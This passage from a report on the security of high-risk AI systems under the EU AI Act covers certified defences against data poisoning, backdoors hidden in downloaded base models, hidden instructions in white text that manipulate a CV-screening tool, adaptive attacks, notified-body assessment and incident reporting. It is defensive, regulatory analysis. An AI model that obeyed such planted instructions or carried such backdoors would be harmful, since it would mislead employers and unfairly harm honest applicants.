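One family of defences guarantees a limit on the effect of each poisoned example. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) splits the training data into separate parts, using a hash of each example to decide which part it goes into. It then trains one classifier on each part and combines their votes. An added example can therefore affect only one classifier and change at most one vote.

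Each changed vote can take one from the winning answer and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. For a given input, the number of poisoned examples that the vote can tolerate is therefore:

tolerated examples = ⌊(n<sub>1</sub> − n<sub>2</sub> − t) / 2⌋

Here n<sub>1</sub> is the number of votes for the winner and n<sub>2</sub> the number for the runner-up. The value of t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. The brackets mean rounding down.

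Suppose the crossing camera uses 250 classifiers, of which 180 vote "pedestrian" and 70 vote "no pedestrian", and a tie would count as "no pedestrian". The result is (180 − 70 − 1) / 2 = 54.5, so up to 54 poisoned examples cannot change the answer. Adding or removing an example counts as one change. Altering an example counts as two, because the old version disappears and the new one may go into a different part.

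On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the method guaranteed the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. On another image collection, it did so against only 20. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later version that uses smaller parts of the training data and lets each contribute to several classifiers.

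The guarantee requires training each classifier on a small fraction of the data, which usually makes the classifier less accurate. To tolerate 250 poisoned examples, a system would need at least 500 classifiers in complete agreement. Training that many is feasible for small image classifiers but hardly for large language models. The guarantee also no longer holds if all the classifiers start from the same downloaded model, because a backdoor in that model could affect all of them.

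The CV tool's provider could adapt the idea by training one small classifier on each employer's records. An attacker who broke into one employer's archive could then change only one vote, however many fake applications they added. If 41 employers' classifiers voted 30 to 11 to shortlist a candidate, the candidate would still be shortlisted even if an attacker corrupted any nine of the archives. However, the classifiers might disagree even without poisoning, since employers look for different things.

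### What to ask of different systems

A provider that trains its own model from scratch can produce nearly all of this evidence, so an assessor can reasonably expect most of it. Records of the data and the training run should come first and show that no single employee could change the data without someone else noticing. Poisoning a copy then shows whether the checks behind those records work. A scan takes little computing compared with training and is worth adding. For a small classifier in a dangerous setting, such as the crossing camera, the provider should at least consider voting and explain why if it decides against it.

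A provider that fine-tunes someone else's model can do all this for its own data but not for the original model. For that model, it can confirm the hash, obtain whatever the supplier will or must disclose, and scan the weights. None of these checks would rule out a carefully hidden backdoor, so the provider also needs measures that work even if one exists. The CV tool could reduce each CV to fixed fields, such as qualifications and years of experience, so that odd phrases never reach the model. It could also rank candidates with a second model from an unrelated supplier and send large disagreements to a recruiter. If the supplier only lets the provider query the model, these measures matter even more, and an assessor should not accept a claim that the model has no backdoor.

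If a system keeps learning, the assessor has to judge the procedure for updates as well as the current version. The provider should quarantine new data until someone has checked it, and keep earlier versions of the system so that it can go back to one. Limits on how much each source may contribute should apply to the total over time. If roughly 250 records are enough to poison the system, an attacker who may add only 25 a month could reach that number in ten months, although clean data might weaken the effect in the meantime. The provider should also repeat the deliberate poisoning on the update process, since controls that worked on the first training set may fail when new records arrive a few at a time. Reese and colleagues list defences for systems that learn in operation among the problems that still need research. For a high-risk use, a system that collects data continuously but retrains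 only at fixed intervals is therefore easier to defend, because each new version can go through the same checks before anyone relies on it.

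## Who decides whether a system passes, by what measure, and for how long?

In most cases the provider decides whether its system passes, using a threshold it has chosen, and the decision stands until the system changes substantially. Outside bodies check some biometric systems and many products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. The AI Act requires providers to set their thresholds before testing but doesn't specify numerical values, so the result depends heavily on who sets the threshold and how well they can attack the system.

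### Who assesses which system

Article 43 of the AI Act assigns each kind of high-risk system to a procedure.

| System | Who assesses it | What the assessor sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, credit scoring and road traffic | The provider, under Annex VI | Everything the provider has |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, under Annex VII, unless the provider has applied standards that cover all the requirements | Documentation and data; parameters as a last resort |
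| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The same, but a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place | The same |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body | The product file, plus most of what Annex VII allows |

Under Annex VI, as summarised by Standard Intelligence, the provider checks that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, that its technical documentation shows compliance with Articles 8 to 15, and that it develops and monitors the system as that documentation describes. The provider can see at least as much of the CV tool as any outside assessor could, but nobody outside the company has to see any of it before sale, and none of the three checks requires a fresh attack on the system. If the documentation describes a weak test, an internal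 reviewer can truthfully confirm that the company ran it as described.

Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that can need assessment by a notified body, as a recital in the amending regulation confirms. They include remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Annex III excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be, so it would not cover ID.me's face checks, even though fraudsters attacked them tens of thousands of times.

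Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, a copy of the statute, shows that the outside scrutiny these systems get depends on whether the provider has applied standards. A provider that has applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission may issue in their place, can choose between Annex VI (internal control) and Annex VII (assessment by a notified body). Otherwise it must use a notified body. Once the missing standards are published, a company selling emotion recognition software could follow them and avoid outside testing. That would be reasonable if the standards required testing against strong attacks, but otherwise it would be worse than requiring a notified body.

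For systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* page. The authority then monitors a system it has approved, and may be slow to admit that it missed something.

Makers of Annex I products follow their own sector's procedure. The July 2026 amendments brought the quality management system and its periodic audits into that assessment, alongside the AI Act's product requirements. Some product laws, including the one for toys, let makers assess themselves if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the European Union's amended text, the maker of a toy with a high-risk AI component may self-assess only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Toymakers can't currently meet that condition.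 Under the same paragraph of the amended text, makers need not choose outside assessment merely because their product contains high-risk AI. The two rules are consistent if the AI component leaves self-assessment available but adds to the standards the maker has to follow.

If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires, but must delegate the work to notified bodies. These assessments will mostly be of biometric systems, because the AI Office's remit over systems built this way excludes Annex I products.

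### What a notified body can look at

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the procedure. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice, declares that it has not lodged the same application with another, and submits its technical documentation. Where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. It may require more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. To do this well, it needs staff who can attack a model as well as review documentation.

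These powers help a good deal against poisoning. An assessor can compare the training data with records of its origin, and could require the provider to poison a copy of the system as a test.

Access to the model's parameters is harder to get, because the notified body must make a reasoned request, and only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. This is a problem for tests that need the parameters from the start, such as a gradient search for adversarial examples or a scan of the weights for backdoors. An assessor could cite the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that queries alone cannot reveal some backdoors, and argue that weeks of queries would be pointless. But a provider with a trade secret to protect might insist that the assessor try anyway. A practical solution is for the notified body to require the provider to run the attack on its own computers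 while the assessor watches and chooses the settings.

A notified body that finds a system non-compliant must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. This is the right remedy for a poisoned system, but it only helps if the provider has found the poisoned records.

After approval, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system. It may visit the premises where the provider develops the AI system and test the AI system again. The annex does not limit those tests to attacks known when the notified body issued the certificate.

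### A shortage of assessors

No reliable public count exists of the bodies that states have designated under the AI Act, but the number is probably small. In May 2026, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation procedures for its members might start only in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess every medical AI product before the duties apply in August 2028.

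As a temporary solution, the amendments let bodies that already assess products under an Annex I law also assess the AI in them, if the authority that approved them has checked their independence and competence against certain rules in the AI Act. These bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, the power lasts 18 months, so it would end six months before the AI duties for these products begin. But the article itself sets a deadline only for the application, so a body that has applied in time can argue that it may continue after that.

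A body's designation does not show much about how well it can attack AI systems. The new Annex XIV sorts bodies by the products, biometric uses and types of technology they may assess. It has codes for systems that process images, for generative AI and for emerging technologies including agents, but none for security testing. A body could therefore hold the right code for a system but have little experience with adversarial examples, so the authority that designates it would have to ask about that experience.

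### Self-assessment or an outside tester?

Self-assessment has advantages for security testing. The provider already has access to the parameters, knows which parts of the system are fragile and can test every version during development. An outside body sees the product late and for a limited time, and it charges by the day. Because there are so few assessors, requiring outside testing for every CV tool would also create a long queue, and many of the tests would probably be superficial.

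The main argument for using outsiders is about incentives, and research on defences gives it some support. Nasr and colleagues re-tested language-model defences, Bullwinkel and colleagues re-tested backdoor scanners, and both got worse results than the developers had reported. Those developers were researchers publishing papers, not companies selling a product, but a company has more money at stake. Nasr and colleagues also had the advantage of designing their attacks after seeing the defences, though real attackers often have the same advantage.

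A notified body is not fully independent either, since the provider chooses and pays it. A body known for finding weaknesses could lose customers. The provider's declaration that it has not applied to another body makes shopping around harder, but does not stop the provider from picking a lenient body at the start.

Under the Act, a provider that assesses its own system can compromise by hiring an outside team to attack it and putting the team's full report in the file. This would be worth doing at least for the attacks at the top of its test plan. To make the report credible, the provider should give the team a fixed budget, agree not to remove findings and record any restrictions on what the team could try.

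### What a maker can rely on without standards

Marcelin reports that the only AI Act standard finished by October 2026 was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft included clauses on testing, data management, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Once the Official Journal cites the standard, following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 but not with Article 15. A company can therefore have excellent written procedures for testing and still sell a CV tool that any applicant can manipulate by hiding an instruction in white type.

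The standard therefore does not exempt providers of biometric systems from assessment by a notified body, because that exemption depends on standards for the product requirements. The cybersecurity standard would help assessors in particular, as would prEN 18285, a planned framework for conformity assessment. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also certifies products, prEN 18285 will specify the phases of an assessment and the types of evidence required for each part of the Act. Delays are likely, since the quality management standard appeared about two months after the 4 August publication date given in a June 2026 catalogue entry.

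Without a cybersecurity standard, the provider has to show directly that its measures satisfy Article 15. Annex IV requires it to describe in detail the solutions it has adopted and to list any other standards or specifications it has used. For the CV tool, the provider could use the NIST classification to show which attacks it considered, ISO/IEC 27090 to support its choice of defences, and the draft European standard to structure the file. None of these documents creates a presumption of conformity that an authority would have to rebut, so the provider's case depends mainly on its own test results.

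### Four ways to set a pass mark

Under Article 9(8), as the European Commission reproduces it, a provider must test the system before it goes on the market, whatever testing it does earlier, against thresholds set in advance that suit the system's intended purpose. A single threshold could hardly suit both a CV tool and a surgical robot. Setting the threshold is also partly a value judgement, because a stricter filter for hidden instructions may reject more honest applicants with unusual CVs, and engineers cannot determine by measurement how many such rejections are acceptable.

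The simplest option is a fixed score, such as a robust accuracy of at least 60%. Anyone can see whether a product has reached it, and all providers face the same requirement. But the score depends on the attack, as Talluri's tests of image models showed. A fixed score also rewards providers for training against the official test, and it becomes too lenient as attacks improve.

A provider can instead compare its system with the state of the art, for instance by requiring that it resist the same attacks at least as well as leading products. This standard fits the wording of Article 8, does not demand the impossible and becomes stricter as the field improves. It is inadequate when the whole field is weak, because the best of a dozen defences that nearly always fail is still unfit for a system that decides who gets a job. It also needs comparable test results. Mishchenko and Mowla (2025), who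 map the AI Act's requirements to verification activities, observe that such evidence remains fragmented between organisations, disciplines and uses. Companies have little reason to publish how often attacks on their products succeed.

Another measure is the effort an attack takes. Manufacturers of safes have long used ratings that give the number of minutes a safe withstands an expert with tools, and evaluators under the Common Criteria consider an attacker's time, expertise, equipment and access. The CV tool might pass if two skilled testers with a copy of the base model fail to find a working instruction in 80 hours. The provider can compare this effort with what an attacker stands to gain. A single applicant will rarely spend 80 hours on one job, but a company that sells doctored CVs to thousands of applicants might. Unlike a safe, a language model can also lose its protection overnight,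 because once one person finds a working instruction and posts it online, anyone can copy it.

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable, including the evidence and assumptions behind each step. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues propose such cases for the robustness of language models. For the CV tool, the main claim might be that applicants cannot use hidden instructions to gain interviews often enough to seriously harm other applicants. This would rest on narrower claims that the tool removes invisible text, that the model rarely obeys visible instructions, and that recruiters notice most of the remaining cases. A test or record would support each narrower claim. The assurance case would also list the strongest objections, such as the possibility that recruiters read only the top ten CVs.

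This is the only one of the four that can deal properly with poisoning, where the evidence consists partly of records and no score would be enough to decide the result. Its weakness is that a well-written argument can make a poor premise hard to notice, such as the single estimate used to exclude adversarial examples from the driverless train's safety argument. An assessor has to challenge the argument as well as test the system, and two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same case.

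| Pass mark | What it does well | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed score | Easy to check and the same for everyone | The result depends on the attack chosen |
| Comparison with the state of the art | Rises as defences improve | The best available may still be poor |
| Cost to the attacker | Relates the test to realistic attackers | The cost collapses once someone publishes the attack |
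| Assurance case | Combines tests, records and reasoning | Persuasive writing can cover a gap |

The best arrangement is probably an assurance case that includes numerical thresholds. The provider would set a threshold and an attacker's budget for each attack it can test, use the state of the art as a minimum, and explain its reasoning openly for the rest. A fixed score alone would most easily satisfy the wording of Article 9(8), but an employer would learn the least from it about whether the CV tool is safe to use.

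### What zero successful attacks proves

Suppose a tester submits 300 CVs with hidden instructions and none of them gets its candidate onto the shortlist. The success rate of such attacks might still be above zero, because the tester might have been lucky. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

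(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 attempts with no successes, the upper bound is about 1%, so if 2,000 applicants a year tried the trick, up to 20 might succeed. One success in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

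The bound applies only to the mixture of attacks that the tester tried. Suppose a provider tests 600 CVs, 50 for each of 12 kinds of instruction, and no attack succeeds. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.5% for the whole mixture but 5.8% for any one kind, because each kind was tried only 50 times. The 5.8% bound applies to an applicant who always uses the kind that the system resists least, so the provider should set a threshold for each kind as well as for the total.

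Repeating the test can also produce a false pass. If the true success rate of attacks on a tool is 1%, a run of 300 attempts has about a 5% chance of recording no successful attacks. A provider that ran the test 20 times and reported only the best run would have a 63% chance of reporting no successful attacks. Fixing the threshold in advance does not prevent this unless the provider also fixes the number of runs and records all of them. If the provider repairs the tool after a failure, it needs new attacks for the next run, since the repair may work only against the old ones.

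The calculation doesn't work against an attacker who adapts, because it assumes that attacks are chosen at random, while such an attacker searches for one that works. If one in a million possible wordings gets past the tool every time, a tester who tries 300 at random has a 0.03% chance of finding it. The tester would report, correctly, that the success rate for random wordings is probably below 1%. But an attacker who finds the wording by studying the base model succeeds at every attempt, and so does everyone who copies it.

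Like the attacker, the tester has to search with an adaptive attack, because more random attempts would not solve the problem. A failed search gives no upper bound on the success rate of a better one, so the tester can honestly report only the effort made, such as "two testers with a copy of the base model found nothing in 80 hours". The 3/n bound is still useful for random faults and for attackers who do not adapt, such as applicants who paste the same tip from a website.

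### The draft standard's acceptance clause

The draft cybersecurity standard has a clause called "Acceptance criteria", but it is unlikely to supply the missing numbers. In the table of contents, the clause is on the same page as the clauses on exploitation testing and red teaming and the start of the documentation chapter, which leaves little room for pass marks for five classes of attack on every kind of high-risk system.

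CEN-CENELEC nevertheless promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves "a given vulnerability-related goal", but someone still has to set that goal. The standard does not create its own risk management system and is meant to feed into the provider's overall one, for which a separate standard is in development. The clause may therefore set out how to define and document a pass mark but leave the level to providers. That would still be an improvement, because an assessor could check that the provider chose its pass mark before the test and gave a reason for it.

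The draft allows alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable". For example, the provider of a CV tool built on a closed model cannot train that model to resist attacks, so it might filter the text and have recruiters check a sample of the results. These measures should still have to pass the same test at the same threshold. Otherwise a provider could use the allowance to lower the required level of protection as well as change the method.

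The word "reasonably" may also allow providers to consider cost, which Article 15 does not mention. If the Official Journal cites the standard with this allowance in it, a provider could claim the presumption of conformity for a measure that no committee has examined. A notified body would at least read the justification for a biometric system, but for a CV tool, only the provider who wrote the justification would judge it before sale.

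### When the system changes

Article 44 limits a notified body's certificate to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the notified body must reassess the system before extending the certificate. A provider's self-assessment has no expiry date.

Both kinds of assessment stop being valid early if the provider substantially modifies the system. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the initial assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the product requirements or alters the intended purpose. Replacing the CV tool's language model would almost certainly count. So would letting the tool send rejection emails, if the provider had not planned for it, because a hidden instruction could then do more damage. Adding a phrase to the tool's blocklist probably would not count as one.

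Security updates should not require a new conformity assessment each time, or companies will delay them. The definition of substantial modification excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment, so the provider can describe in its documentation which parts it expects to update, within what limits, and which attack tests each update has to pass. Saying only that it "may improve security" should not be enough, because an assessor could not judge from that how the updates would affect the system.

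Article 43(4) applies the same idea to systems that continue to learn. Changes do not require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment. The provider of a CV tool that learns from recruiters' choices might plan to retrain it monthly on checked records, limit how many records each employer contributes, and return to the earlier version if a set of attack tests gives worse results.

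An attacker who poisons those records causes a change that nobody planned. Annex VII deals with this fairly well, because a provider must tell its notified body about changes it "otherwise becomes aware of" as well as intended changes that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. Under self-assessment, the provider makes that decision alone. The amended rule for Annex I products does not include this part of Annex VII, so their sectors' own rules on changes apply.

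The exemption for systems already on the market also covers later sales. According to a recital in the amending regulation, a maker that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the high-risk rules applied may keep selling identical units of that type and model. A CV tool first sold in November 2027 could still be on sale to private employers in 2032, with the same weakness to hidden instructions, if its design had not changed. The crossing camera, however, would have to comply by 2 August 2030 because it is intended for public authorities.

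### When only the attacks change

A newly published attack does not trigger a new conformity assessment, because it does not modify the system. But Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle, and Article 9 requires continuous risk management. If the attack shows that the CV tool no longer complies, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate for the same reason.

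The provider first has to notice that a new attack has made its test result out of date. This is easier if the threshold is based on the attacker's effort. If the provider claimed that an attack would take 80 hours, a published method that takes five minutes clearly shows the claim no longer holds. A record of zero successes in 300 attempts gives no such warning, because it stays the same after the method is published. The draft standard has a clause called "Life cycle triggers", which presumably lists events after which providers must test again. Those events should include the publication of a working attack on a similar system and a change to a supplier's model.

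Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for recruitment tools. The template will be voluntary, because the July amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a binding one.

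Ordinary performance data will miss many attacks. A backdoor that favours five applicants among 50,000 barely changes an average, and employers see only the shortlist. The provider could instead count how often its filter removes invisible text, look for sudden clusters of similar, high-scoring CVs, and rerun some of its attack tests every month on the version in use. A rise in removed text would show that applicants have learned of a trick, perhaps before any of them finds a version that works.

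### When an attack causes harm

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. They must report as soon as they establish that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers may send an incomplete report first, which helps after a poisoning attack because the planted records can take weeks to find. Reports on systems under the AI Office's supervision go to that office, which passes the information to the national authority.

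An incident counts as serious because of its consequences, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A successful attack without such consequences does not have to be reported under this article. For example, the maker of a crossing camera does not have to report that a photograph taped to a lamp post held up traffic for an evening, but must report an attack in which a printed pattern hides a pedestrian and a car seriously injures them. The authority therefore learns of the weakness only after someone has been hurt, even though the traffic delay was a clear warning. For connected products, the Cyber Resilience Act partly fills this gap by requiring reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities even if no one was harmed. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights,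 and the device rules cover injuries.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the provider finds a backdoor, deleting the poisoned records and retraining the model at once could destroy the evidence of how the attacker planted it. The provider should first take the system out of use and keep an exact copy of the model, the data and the logs. Replacing the model may count as a substantial modification, in which case the provider must assess the system again before putting it back on the market.
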